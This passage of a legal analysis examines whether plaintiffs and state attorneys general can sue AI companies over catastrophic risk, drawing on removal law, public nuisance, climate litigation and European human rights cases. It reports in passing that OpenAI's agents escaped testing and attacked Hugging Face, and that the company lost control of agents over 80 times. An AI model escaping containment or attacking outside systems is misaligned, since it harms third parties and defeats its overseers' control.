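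The other main ground is that the plaintiff's claim depends on federal law. A federal defence, such as the company's right to free speech, is not enough. The three policies that the nonprofits cite are all Californian, so the companies have little basis for this argument. They would have a stronger one if the nonprofits had based their "unlawful" claim on a federal hacking law.

Even a successful removal could put the companies in an awkward position, because the party that wants to be in federal court has to show that the court has jurisdiction, which includes standing. Anthropic and the others would have to argue that their technology had injured the nonprofits. If they argued that it had not, they would give the judge a reason to send the case back to state court in San Francisco.

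In *Collier v. SP Plus* (2018), two customers sued a car park operator in an Illinois state court because its receipts showed the expiry dates of their bank cards. The company removed the case to federal court and a week later asked that court to dismiss it for lack of standing. The trial judge dismissed it, but the Seventh Circuit reversed. Under federal law, a removed case "shall be remanded" if the federal court lacks jurisdiction, so the customers were entitled to go back to state court.

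The Ninth Circuit, which includes California, Nevada and Hawaii, follows the same rule. It has previously allowed dismissal when a state court would certainly dismiss the case too, though it has questioned whether that exception survives. Dismissal would rarely be certain in a state with its own, looser standing rule.

Hunt filed his suit in federal court, so Judge Otake had no state court to return it to and dismissed it. If he had filed in a Hawaii court and OpenAI had removed the case, she would ordinarily have sent it back there after finding that he lacked standing. Similarly, if the Nevada resident sued in a Nevada court, the company could probably remove the case because the company is from another state, but it could not then use Article III to end the suit.

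Removal can still help a defendant by delaying the case. San Mateo County sued oil companies over climate change in a California court in July 2017, and the companies removed the case to federal court. Judge Chhabria ruled in 2018 that it belonged in state court, but he put his order on hold during the appeal. The dispute over which court should hear the case lasted until April 2023, when the U.S. Supreme Court declined to review it.

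Defendants cannot appeal most remand orders. The oil companies got theirs reviewed by claiming, among other things, that they had acted under the direction of federal officers. An AI company with military contracts might make the same claim. The company would have to connect those contracts to the conduct in the suit, and training a commercial chatbot does not look much like acting under military direction. But even a weak argument could delay the case for years, and the models that the nonprofits fear may arrive before then.

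### One judge and a national industry

If the case stays in San Francisco, the companies can still object that one judge, now from a single city, would be setting national policy. The timing of the suit strengthens this objection because lawmakers may be about to decide the question themselves. According to Swenson, the nonprofits filed just after midterm elections in which Democrats, who have stressed the need to regulate AI, won back control of Congress.

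The nonprofits can argue that they are asking a court to apply existing California law to companies that chose to base themselves there. Robert Weissman, co-president of Public Citizen, makes this argument in a statement published in Orlando Advocate's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*. State court decisions often have national effects, since a manufacturer that loses a product case in one state may change the product everywhere. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a California law on the treatment of pigs even though most of the affected farms were in other states. But that law covered only pork sold in California, whereas an order against training would control what the companies build for everyone.

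The complaint about unelected judges is weaker here because San Francisco's judges face elections, although people in Nevada can't vote in them. The companies could also return to the federal system. In *ASARCO*, the mining companies that had lost in Arizona's courts could take the case to the U.S. Supreme Court because the judgment had injured them, even though the taxpayers and teachers who sued them would have lacked federal standing. An AI company ordered to stop training could do the same if it had raised a federal issue such as free speech.

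California judges also have their own abstention doctrine, which lets them decline to hear a UCL claim if deciding it would mean making complex economic policy or doing an agency's job, or if an injunction would be too burdensome to supervise. In *Desert Healthcare District v. PacifiCare* (2001), a hospital owner sued a health insurer after a middleman went bankrupt without paying the hospital. The court abstained because it would have had to work out how insurers should pay and oversee such middlemen. Another court abstained in *Alvarado v. Selma Convalescent Hospital* (2007), where residents' lawyers wanted it to enforce nursing-home staffing levels that a state department already regulated.

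A judge hearing the AI suit would have to decide how much risk is acceptable in one of the country's largest industries, and then whether each new system was "more capable" than an old one. The nonprofits' best reply is that no agency licenses frontier models, so the judge would not be taking over an agency's work. They could cite *Arce v. Kaiser Foundation Health Plan* (2010), in which a court let parents challenge a health plan's refusal to cover certain autism treatments. The judge had only to interpret a contract and a statute, which is ordinary judicial work. The more the nonprofits rely on specific laws, such as those against unauthorised computer access, the more their suit resembles *Arce*. A claim that building superintelligence is unfair in itself is much more like *Desert Healthcare*.

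The companies may also argue that California has already decided how to regulate frontier AI. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter AI safety bill, in 2024, and a year later he signed SB 53, which regulates frontier developers but lets them keep building. Under *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), a court cannot use the UCL to punish conduct that the legislature has clearly permitted. But under the same case, failing to ban conduct does not count as permitting it. SB 53 does not expressly authorise anyone to train a model they cannot control, so the nonprofits have a fair argument that this defence does not apply.

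## Public nuisance and suits by state attorneys general

A state attorney general can sue an AI company on behalf of the public without having lost anything, whereas the four nonprofits in San Francisco had to count diverted staff hours to show a loss. Ten attorneys general have sued OpenAI for public nuisance: Florida's in June 2026, eight more in October, and California's in November. Florida and the eight October states also want judges to restrict which models the company may develop.

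### What makes a nuisance public

Public nuisance began as an offence against the English Crown, which people committed by blocking a highway, say, or fouling the air of a town. Many American courts now start from the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute. Broadly, a plaintiff has to prove three things:

- The defendant interfered with a right that belongs to the general public, such as health, safety or the use of a road.
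- The interference was unreasonable, for example because it was serious, because a law forbade it, or because its effects would last and the defendant had reason to know it.
- The defendant caused it through conduct that was intentional, negligent or abnormally dangerous.

A public right is more than a large number of private ones. In 2008, Rhode Island's Supreme Court overturned a verdict against lead paint makers on this ground, although the paint had poisoned many children. If a chatbot harms a thousand teenagers, its maker can likewise argue that each has a private claim and that nobody has violated a public right, but it could hardly argue this about a loss of control that endangers everyone at once.

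But a harm to everyone creates a different problem for the Nevada resident, because a private plaintiff must show a "special injury" to sue over a public nuisance. The requirement dates from an English case of the 1530s, in which a man sued because someone had blocked the road he used. One judge thought only the Crown should punish such an offence, since otherwise every traveller could sue. Another, Anthony Fitzherbert, answered that a rider who fell into a ditch dug across the highway should have a claim, because he had suffered more than other people. Courts have followed Fitzherbert ever since. California's Civil Code, for example, lets a private person sue over a public nuisance only if it is "specially injurious" to that person.

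Under the *Restatement*, bodily injury is normally different in kind from the public's inconvenience, so the resident could argue that her own death would be a different kind of harm. The company would reply that she has not been hurt and that the rest of the public faces the same risk of death.

An attorney general does not have to win that argument, because the public's claim belongs to the state, as it once belonged to the Crown. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted a similar idea in *Georgia v. Tennessee Copper* (1907), where Georgia had sued over fumes from smelters across its border. Justice Holmes wrote that a state has an interest in "all the earth and air within its domain", no matter who owns the land.

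A suit by an attorney general also partly answers Scalia's argument that elected officials should deal with dangers to the majority, because voters elect the attorneys general of all ten states, although a judge would still decide the case. But the resident cannot make an attorney general sue, or keep the suit going if the state prefers to settle. According to Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*, only Florida and New Mexico rejected an $18 billion settlement with Meta over child safety. Money may be a reasonable outcome in that dispute, but it would not prevent an extinction.

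### Stopping a nuisance before it starts

A court can also act on a claim of anticipatory nuisance, which a plaintiff brings before the interference has occurred. Judges are cautious about these claims because the defendant may never harm anyone. They are more willing to act if the planned activity would be a nuisance wherever and however the defendant carried it out. Most activities, including burying waste and training AI models, are lawful in themselves, and the danger depends on how and where someone does them. In such cases courts commonly ask for proof that the harm is reasonably certain or highly probable. William Prosser's treatise on torts distinguished harm that is "highly probable" from harm that is "merely uncertain or contingent", for which the plaintiff may have to wait.

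In *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), the Illinois Supreme Court applied Prosser's test and closed a hazardous-waste landfill that was not known to have poisoned anyone. The case is probably the best precedent for a nuisance suit over catastrophic AI risk. SCA began burying drums of toxic waste, including PCBs, solvents and cyanide, in late 1976. Its 130-acre site lay partly inside Wilsonville, a village of about 700 people, and above an abandoned coal mine. The state environmental agency had given SCA permits. The village sued in April 1977, and the Illinois attorney general filed a similar suit.

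The trial lasted 104 days. The plaintiffs' experts testified that the ground above the mine would sink and crack the clay around the trenches, so that chemicals could escape into the groundwater. One of them also warned that chemicals from different drums could react and explode. SCA's experts replied that the clay would hold the waste, that there would be no explosion, and that the landfill was among the most advanced in the country. The trial judge believed the plaintiffs and ordered SCA to close the site, dig up the waste and take it away.

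The Illinois Supreme Court upheld the order without dissent. The justices found the harm highly probable, rejecting SCA's argument that it was speculative. The ground was already sinking, years earlier than expected, and SCA's own samples suggested that the soil let through more liquid than the company had predicted. Trucks serving the site had also brought spills, dust and smells to the village. The court acknowledged that society needs somewhere to put dangerous waste, but held that a permanent site had to be in a secure place. State geologists later found that some chemicals had moved through the clay at least 100 times faster than predicted.

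In a concurrence, Justice Howard Ryan agreed with the result but thought Prosser's test was too strict. He wrote that the more severe the possible harm, the less likely it should have to be before a court steps in. He would have closed the landfill even if the plaintiffs had proved a much lower probability of harm. Otherwise, he warned, a company doing something extremely dangerous could carry on until it had "driven an entire community to the brink of certain disaster".

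A plaintiff who proves a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe loses if the harm must be highly probable, but may win under Ryan's approach. However, Ryan wrote only for himself, and even the majority's opinion binds only Illinois courts.

Ryan's approach resembles the sliding scale in *Baur v. Veneman*, the mad cow case, but an attorney general can apply it to smaller probabilities because a state sues for all its residents. Florida has about 23 million people, so even a one-in-a-million chance that all of them die comes to 23 expected deaths, and almost any frightening theory could justify an injunction. Ryan did not have this problem, because the chemicals were already in the ground and experts could measure the soil. A judge who adopted his approach for AI would need solid evidence that the danger was real before accepting a low probability.

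### Florida's suit against OpenAI

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. Prosecutors had reviewed the ChatGPT logs of a man accused of killing two people at Florida State University, and the suit began largely as a case about the chatbot's effects on its users. Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT* reports that the complaint has ten counts, all under Florida law, including negligence, defective design, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. Uthmeier asks the court to "abate what has become a dangerous public nuisance". Because he alleges a nuisance that already exists, Florida does not need the anticipatory theory for this part of its case.

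OpenAI moved the suit to federal court on 2 July, arguing that one count made the dispute a federal one. In that count, Florida alleges that the company collected young children's data without the parental consent that a federal rule requires. Florida called the removal "preposterous" and accused the company of wanting to delay the case. In September, about ten weeks after the move, Judge Aileen Cannon sent the case back to state court, as Dickerson (2026) reported in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*.

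On 28 September, Uthmeier asked the circuit court in Highlands County for a temporary injunction. He wants OpenAI to stop developing any AI models without independent third-party safeguards and approval while the case continues, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI*. His other requests are closer to the original complaint. He wants the company to stop offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida and to stop describing it as safe. He also wants the chatbot to stop referring to itself in the first person, according to WPTV's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (2026).

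Much of Uthmeier's evidence about catastrophic risk comes from people at OpenAI. Paul Christiano, a new board member, said that month that he saw "a meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, wrote that "broader interventions are required". Five days before the motion, Altman told the UN Security Council that companies should not train models unless they could make an extremely strong case for keeping them under human control. According to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*, Uthmeier argued that the defendants "have asked the government to tie them to the mast" and offered to do so.

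OpenAI will find these statements hard to dismiss as outsiders' alarmism. They are less useful for proving how likely a catastrophe is, because "a meaningful risk" could mean 2% or 40%. Prosser's test would require a catastrophe to be highly probable, and none of the three men said that it was.

Uthmeier may have an easier route than nuisance. WPTV reports that he relies on Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, which expressly allows the state to seek injunctions. He argues that he therefore has to show only that he will probably win, not that the public would suffer irreparable harm in the meantime. If the judge agrees, Florida can avoid one difficult argument about the future, but it would still have to connect the order to the violation. If OpenAI misled Floridians about ChatGPT's safety, a judge could readily order it to stop. To restrict the training of new models, the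 judge would probably also have to find that the training itself was an unfair practice.

An injunction might also not reach OpenAI's work outside Florida. Tom's Hardware notes that the provision Uthmeier cites makes an injunction "effective throughout the state", and it questions whether a Florida court could control model development elsewhere. A court with authority over a company can sometimes tell it what to do in another state. But OpenAI, which is based in San Francisco, would argue that the statute protects Floridians without letting Florida judges supervise research in California. Altman has also reserved the argument that Florida's courts have no jurisdiction over him personally.

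OpenAI answered the motion by pointing out that it had already paused training of its most capable models, and said it would resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards. It also said it wanted rules for the whole industry, "not just one company". No ruling on Uthmeier's request had been reported by late November.

### Eight more states, then California

On 14 October, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. They accuse the company of breaking consumer protection laws and of creating a public nuisance by endangering residents' health and safety. West Virginia filed in Mason County Circuit Court, according to Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*. Arizona's attorney general is a Democrat and the others are Republicans.

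Most of the reported allegations concern ChatGPT users, including some whom it allegedly encouraged to harm themselves or helped to plan violence. But Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI* reports that West Virginia's complaint also refers to "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse", and that Montana's cites warnings from OpenAI and Altman about human extinction. According to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026), the states want courts to bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that those models are aligned with human values.

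Researchers have no agreed method for ensuring this, so the condition could amount to a ban. Like Florida, the states would also have to connect the order to the violation. Proof that ChatGPT gives teenagers dangerous advice would support changes to ChatGPT, but it would be little evidence that a model that redesigns itself is dangerous. The states would have to prove that danger to get an order restricting such models.

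OpenAI replied that it had built age-specific protections that many other AI products lack, and repeated that it wanted industry-wide policies. All eight suits still appeared to be pending in mid-November. Texas has also sued OpenAI, but under the state's consumer protection statute, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors*.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November in San Francisco Superior Court, where the nonprofits had filed four days earlier. Unlike them, he does not have to show lost money or property under the Unfair Competition Law. His complaint is mainly about how OpenAI tests its models, with a focus on the July escape, in which the company's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Bonta called the attack "the predictable result" of a culture that puts growth ahead of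 safety, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that he argues the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. He wants injunctions, civil penalties and the profits from the alleged misconduct. OpenAI objected that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major lab has identified.

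Bonta's nuisance claim is the most conventional of the ten, even though it concerns runaway software. The interference he describes has already happened several times, and he wants a judge to stop the practice that caused it, so he can win without proving anything about extinction. The order would probably also be more modest, since a company could comply by testing its models securely.

### What happened to the climate suits

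State officials have used public nuisance law to sue over a global danger before. In 2004, eight states, New York City and three land trusts sued five power companies that together emitted about 650 million tons of carbon dioxide a year, roughly 2.5% of the world's human-caused total. They asked a federal court to cap those emissions and then reduce them every year for at least a decade.

In *American Electric Power v. Connecticut* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court split four to four on whether the plaintiffs had standing, which left in place a lower court's ruling that they did. The Court then unanimously rejected their nuisance claim, which rested on federal common law, meaning law made by federal judges. Justice Ginsburg wrote that the Clean Air Act had displaced the claim by authorizing the Environmental Protection Agency to regulate the carbon dioxide emissions at issue, whether or not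 the agency had done so. She added that judges "lack the scientific, economic, and technological resources" of an agency.

The Alaskan village of Kivalina lost for the same reason. Its roughly 400 residents live on a narrow strip of land that winter storms are eroding because there is less sea ice to protect it. In 2008 the village sued ExxonMobil and other energy companies for the cost of moving, which it put at up to $400 million. A federal judge dismissed the case as a political question and for lack of standing, since nobody could trace the erosion to particular companies' emissions. The Ninth Circuit affirmed in 2012, holding that the Clean Air Act had displaced the claim, even though the Act offered the village no compensation.

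Congress has not passed an equivalent of the Clean Air Act for frontier AI, so an AI company cannot yet use this defence. Even a weak federal law might make it available. According to Hindustan Times, an executive order of December 2025 calls for a "minimally burdensome national standard" on AI in place of fifty state ones, but an executive order is not a statute.

The ten attorneys general rely on state law, which *American Electric Power* left open. *Suncor v. Boulder County* may settle to what extent state-law claims can proceed. The city and county of Boulder, Colorado, sued ExxonMobil and Suncor in 2018 for part of the cost of climate disasters, arguing that the companies had misled the public about fossil fuels. The Colorado Supreme Court let the case go ahead by five votes to two in May 2025, according to Common Dreams' *Supreme Court Justices Skeptical of Big Oil Bid* (2026). The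 companies took the case to the U.S. Supreme Court, which heard arguments on 5 October 2026.

Justice Kavanaugh repeatedly said that earlier decisions had made interstate pollution a matter of federal law, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court wrestles with energy companies' bid to block major climate-change lawsuit*. Chief Justice Roberts pointed out that state courts often hear cases about conduct elsewhere. Justice Kagan compared the suit to those against tobacco and opioid companies, and asked why federal law would block only this one. Justice Alito did not take part, so the Court could split four to four, which would leave the Colorado ruling in place. It could also decide that it took the case too early. The decision was still "forthcoming" on 20 November, according to the lawyers Andrée, Christensen and Paul in *How 3 Pending Cases May Reshape State GHG Liability Rules* (2026).

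Aspen Public Radio's *Supreme Court hears Boulder climate case* (2026) reports that Boulder's lawyer told the justices the suit was "not an effort to reduce emissions". Boulder wants money for damage in Colorado. Camacho and Glicksman (2026), in *The Polluter-Pays Principle and Its Enemies*, likewise argue that damages and local remedies do not reach across state borders in a way that would justify federal control. Florida and the eight October states cannot make that argument for an order to stop developing models.

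The companies in *Suncor* also distinguish the state where pollution starts from the state where it does harm. In *International Paper v. Ouellette* (1987), the Supreme Court held that people in Vermont could sue a New York paper mill that polluted their lake under New York's nuisance law, but not under Vermont's. That ruling interpreted the Clean Water Act, so it would not automatically apply to AI. But if the Court extended the distinction beyond pollution, California would be in the best position of the ten states because OpenAI is based there.

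West Virginia would be in an awkward position, because OpenAI's lawyers could answer its suit with some of the state's own arguments about the limits of state power. West Virginia made those arguments when it led 22 states in challenging a New York law that made fossil fuel companies pay for adapting to climate change. A federal judge struck down the law in August, holding that federal law controlled the matter, according to Legal 500's *New York Defendants To Appeal Decisions Striking Down New York's Climate Change* (2026).

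### Opioids and the control of a product

OpenAI can also argue that public nuisance does not cover products. Oklahoma's attorney general sued Johnson & Johnson for worsening the opioid epidemic through misleading marketing, and a trial judge ordered the company to pay $465 million. In *Oklahoma v. Johnson & Johnson* (2021), the state's Supreme Court reversed 5–1. It wrote that nuisance law was for "discrete, localized problems, not policy problems". It reasoned that selling a lawful product rarely violates a public right, that a manufacturer does not control a product after selling it, and that the state's theory could make manufacturers liable forever.

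Courts in other states are more willing to allow public nuisance claims. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeal court upheld a ruling that three companies were liable for promoting lead paint for homes while knowing its dangers. In 2026, New Mexico won a $567 million order against Meta to abate a public nuisance, Tom's Hardware reports.

The Oklahoma court's point about control is weaker against an AI company than against a drug maker. Johnson & Johnson could not take back a pill that a patient had swallowed, but OpenAI runs ChatGPT on servers it controls and can change it overnight. Its control over an unreleased model should be greater still. A company training such a model is more like SCA, which kept the dangerous material on its own site, than like a drug maker. The state's argument is weaker if the company publishes the model for anyone to download. A judge in a state that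 followed Oklahoma would also probably treat human extinction as one of the "policy problems".

### The state's burden of proof

A state can win the right to sue over a future danger and still lose on the evidence. In 1900, Chicago opened a canal that sent its sewage away from Lake Michigan and towards the Mississippi, from which St. Louis drew its drinking water. Missouri sued immediately, saying the sewage would spread typhoid. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed in 1901 to hear the case, but ruled against Missouri in *Missouri v. Illinois* (1906). Experts disagreed over whether the bacteria could survive a journey of more than 350 miles, and Missouri's own towns were putting sewage into the river. Justice Holmes wrote that such a case had to be "of serious magnitude, clearly and fully proved".

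An attorney general today can demand information before filing suit, which is an advantage over the Nevada resident in meeting that burden. Tom's Hardware reports that 42 attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI in June. According to IBTimes UK, Bonta alleges in his complaint that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing. The resident would normally have to survive a motion to dismiss before she could obtain such information.

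Those incidents are good evidence that OpenAI's containment fails and may fail again soon, but much weaker evidence that a failure will kill anyone. In Wilsonville, the experts could examine the drums, the clay and the sinking ground, and explain how they would lead to a poisoned well. To meet even Justice Ryan's lower standard, Iowa would need an expert who could explain how agents that broke into Hugging Face might lead to a model that kills people in Des Moines, and roughly how likely that is.

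## The view that human rights law protects against future harm

A plaintiff who fears an AI catastrophe can sue a government instead of a company. In many countries the state has a legal duty to protect people's lives from dangers it knows about, even when a private business creates the danger. If the state does nothing to stop the danger, the plaintiff can ask a court to order the state to act.

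This view is of little use to the Nevada resident in the United States. In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Constitution does not generally require the government to protect people from private violence. County officials had received repeated reports that a father was beating his young son, and had left the boy with him. Suppose, however, that the Nevada resident has a cousin who shares her fears and lives in London, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters. The UK is one of 46 countries that have joined the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 2 protects the right to life, and Article 8 protects private and family life.

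### What a state must do about a known danger

In 1991, experts warned the authorities in Istanbul that methane might explode at a rubbish tip next to a settlement of makeshift homes. Nobody dealt with the gas, and two years later it exploded, burying about ten homes in waste and killing 39 people. The European Court of Human Rights held in *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004) that Turkey had violated the right to life by breaching what lawyers call a positive obligation. Besides refraining from killing people, a state must license and supervise dangerous activities and enforce its own rules about them.

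Under the test from *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), a state has a duty to prevent a death only if the authorities knew, or ought to have known, of a "real and immediate" risk to someone's life. In that case, a teacher had shot a pupil and killed the boy's father. An engineer could have measured the gas at the rubbish tip, but the cousin in London has no such measurement for an AI model, and nobody has died yet.

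### *Urgenda*

Urgenda, an environmental foundation, asked the Dutch courts to order the state to cut greenhouse gas emissions by 40%, or at least 25%, from 1990 levels by the end of 2020. A district court ordered the 25% cut in 2015, and the Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2019) upheld the order. The Supreme Court held that Articles 2 and 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights cover environmental dangers to a whole population, even if the harm will come only in the long term. According to International IDEA's *Urgenda Foundation v State of the Netherlands (Supreme Court, 2019)*, no earlier case had applied the Convention to climate obligations.

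The state objected that Dutch emissions were a small part of the world's total. The judges answered that each country is responsible for its own share. An AI plaintiff would want to give the same answer, because Judge Otake accepted a similar objection from OpenAI in *Hunt*. But Britain's share of the danger from AI is much harder to measure than a country's share of emissions, which anyone can look up. It is also hard to say how much safer the world would be if Britain alone regulated its developers.

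The Dutch judges took the 25% figure from a scenario published in 2007 by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body. In that scenario, developed countries cut emissions by 25–40% by 2020 to keep warming below 2°C. Almost every country had endorsed those cuts at later climate conferences. The Netherlands had aimed for 30% until 2011, then switched to a European target of 20% without explaining why the lower figure was safe. The Supreme Court of the Netherlands upheld the lowest figure in the accepted range and left the government to decide how to reach it. Dutch emissions in 2020 were about 25% below their 1990 level, partly because of the pandemic.

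Dutch law lets a foundation sue to protect other people's interests, so Urgenda did not have to show that climate change had hurt it. The state agreed that the danger was real, so Urgenda did not have to prove that either. The parties mainly disagreed about how fast to act.

### *Neubauer* and the freedoms of later years

Germany's 2019 climate law required a 55% cut in emissions by 2030. Several groups of mostly young people, including the activist Luisa Neubauer, challenged it in a case known as *Neubauer*. In the Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the First Senate of 24 March 2021* (2021), the judges agreed that the state must protect life and health from climate change. They did not find that Germany had breached this duty, but the young people won on another ground.

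Krämer-Hoppe explains in *The Climate Protection Order of the Federal Constitutional Court of Germany* that the emissions the Federal Climate Change Act allowed until 2030 would have nearly exhausted what Germany could still emit. The German constitution obliges the state to act on climate change, so a later government would have had to make very steep cuts. These would have restricted heating, driving and most other activities, because they still cause emissions. The judges held that the Act endangered the complainants' future freedom because it postponed so much of the burden. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Constitutional complaints against the Federal Climate Change Act partially successful* (2021) states that the Act lacked sufficient rules for cuts from 2031 onwards. Parliament raised the 2030 target for emission cuts to 65% within months.

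The court also rejected the idea that a complainant must be worse off than everyone else, reasoning that a person's own rights can be at stake no matter how many others are in the same position. Judge Otake had faulted Hunt on this point, so Hunt might have done better on it in a German court.

A German plaintiff could try to adapt the argument about freedom by saying that if the state lets developers race ahead now, a later government will have to impose emergency controls, perhaps by seizing chips or monitoring what people do on their computers. But the judges in *Neubauer* could use a carbon budget to estimate how harsh the later cuts would be, and there is no such budget for AI. Her argument would also protect only the freedom of people who survive, which is not the main worry of someone who fears extinction.

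### Why Strasbourg admitted an association and refused four women

The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024) is the leading European ruling on who may sue over a danger to everyone. Four elderly women and an association of more than 2,000 others, whose average age was 73, complained that Switzerland was doing too little about climate change. Heatwaves are especially dangerous for older women.

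To bring a case before the European Court of Human Rights, a person needs victim status, the court's counterpart to standing. She must show that the state's conduct affects her personally and directly. The Convention does not allow an *actio popularis*, a suit that anybody can bring in the public interest. The court grants victim status for a future violation only in "highly exceptional circumstances", and the applicant must produce convincing evidence that the violation is likely to affect her.

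Climate change puts nearly everyone at some risk, so the judges could not let everyone at risk bring a case. They were also wary of a rule so strict that no one could challenge even an obvious failure by a government. They decided that an individual applicant must face a high intensity of exposure to the effects of climate change and have a pressing need for individual protection because measures to reduce the harm are missing or inadequate.

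The four women did not meet these conditions. The court accepted that heatwaves had affected their quality of life, but found that none had a critical medical condition that available precautions could not relieve. One had asthma but had never seen a doctor about heatwaves.

The association instead had to be lawfully established, have the defence of human rights among its purposes, and be genuinely qualified to represent people threatened by climate change. It did not have to show that any of its members could have sued alone. The European Court of Human Rights reasoned that climate suits are complex and expensive, and that an association may be the only way people with little political influence can be heard. It also took into account the Swiss courts' refusal to hear the women's claims.

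This is nearly the reverse of the American rule, under which an association can sue for its members only if at least one of them could sue individually. The German court in *Neubauer* also did the reverse, hearing the individuals and turning away two environmental associations. *Climate change litigation and the boundaries of victim Status in ECHR law* concludes that the Strasbourg ruling effectively excludes individuals. Judge Tim Eicke, the only dissenter on the main climate claim, objected instead that his colleagues had created the kind of public interest suit they said they were avoiding.

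The association won. Switzerland had aimed to cut emissions by 20% by 2020 but managed only about 11%. Voters had rejected a tougher law in a 2021 referendum, and the replacement set no targets for the years after 2024. The court held that states have little discretion over whether to aim for carbon neutrality but a lot over how to reach it. It rejected the referendum as an excuse, reasoning that "democracy cannot be reduced to the will of the majority" when the majority disregards the law. This reasoning directly counters Scalia's view that elections are the remedy for dangers to everyone. But the judges could not force Switzerland to comply, and two months later both chambers of its parliament declared that the country had already done enough.

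The cousin in London would find one of the two conditions for individuals easier to meet than the other. If the danger is real, she needs protection more than the elderly women did, because they could buy a fan or stay indoors, while nobody can take precautions at home against extinction. But she would have trouble proving that her exposure is high, because she is no more exposed than anyone else. She would do better to join an association, if the court were willing to extend its new rule from climate change to AI.

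### Poisoned land and scientific doubt

The court declined to extend that rule in its next major environmental case, *Cannavacciuolo v. Italy* (2025). For decades, criminal groups had dumped, buried and burned toxic waste around Naples, in an area of about 2.9 million people that Italians call the Land of Fires. Researchers had found high rates of cancer there, but it was hard to prove that the waste had made any particular person ill. The people who lived nearby won, but the court refused to hear the five associations that had joined the complaint, because the special reasons for admitting associations in climate cases did not apply.

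The court held unanimously that Italy had violated the residents' right to life. The residents did not have to prove that the waste had caused their illnesses. The court reasoned that doubt about the waste's exact effects did not relieve Italy of its duty to protect people, because that duty includes finding out how serious a risk is. It gave Italy two years to put a comprehensive plan into effect.

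This would help an AI plaintiff whose government had never examined the danger, because the government could not use its own ignorance as a defense. But in Italy the pollution was already in the soil and the doubt was about whom it had harmed, whereas experts disagree about whether the danger from AI exists at all. Italy had also officially listed 90 municipalities as affected, and the court turned away applicants who lived outside them, but no such list identifies who would be in danger from AI.

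### Two advisory opinions

In July 2025, two international courts published advisory opinions on climate change. Advisory opinions do not decide disputes, so nobody had to prove an injury first.

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights, answering questions from Chile and Colombia, recognised a right to a healthy climate and told states to make it easier for people to bring climate cases and prove causation. Three weeks later the International Court of Justice (ICJ), which hears disputes between states, answered a request from the UN General Assembly. It unanimously held that every state must use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate. A state that fails to regulate its private companies' emissions may therefore be breaking international law.

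Neither opinion is binding, although national judges may follow them. Both depend heavily on climate science, and the ICJ also relied on climate treaties. The principle most relevant to AI comes from an older case, *Corfu Channel* (1949), in which the ICJ held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to harm other states. That case concerned mines that badly damaged two British destroyers and killed 44 sailors. The rule might apply if an American AI company put the world in danger, but the United States no longer accepts the ICJ's general jurisdiction and would have to agree to the case.

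### Clementines, nuclear tests and the wrong country

Bringing a case in the European Union's own courts is much harder than in the court in Strasbourg. A private person can challenge EU legislation directly only if it concerns her individually. In *Plaumann v. Commission* (1963), a German importer challenged a decision about the duty on clementines. The EU's Court of Justice held that the decision did not concern the importer individually, because anyone could import clementines.

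In *Carvalho v. Parliament and Council* (2021), families from Europe, Kenya and Fiji sued for deeper emissions cuts than the EU's target of 40% by 2030. They objected that under the *Plaumann* test, the more people a law harms, the fewer can challenge it. The Court of Justice kept the test, accepting that climate change affects people in different ways but holding that this did not single out any of the families. An EU citizen who challenged the EU's AI Act as too weak would fail for the same reason, since extinction would affect everybody. She could sue in a national court and ask it to refer the question to the Court of Justice, but the national court might refuse.

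The Strasbourg court rejected another climate case, *Duarte Agostinho v. Portugal and 32 Others* (2024), on the day it decided *KlimaSeniorinnen*. Six young Portuguese people had complained about emissions from most of Europe. The court held that only Portugal had jurisdiction over them, and that they should have tried the Portuguese courts first. The jurisdiction ruling is a serious obstacle for AI cases, because most frontier developers are in the United States or China, and neither country has joined the Convention. A person in Lisbon could complain only about Portugal, which has few frontier developers to regulate. The cousin is better placed because her own government can regulate Google DeepMind.

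The closest precedent to an AI case is also among the least encouraging. In 1995, France announced that it would resume underground nuclear tests in French Polynesia. Vaihere Bordes and John Temeharo, who lived there, complained to the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. They feared that the explosions would crack the atolls and cause a catastrophic accident. France had finished its tests by the time the Committee ruled in *Bordes and Temeharo v. France* (1996). The Committee refused to consider the complaint because the two residents had not shown that harm had occurred or was imminent. Scientists disagreed about the danger, and the Committee said it could not determine who was right.

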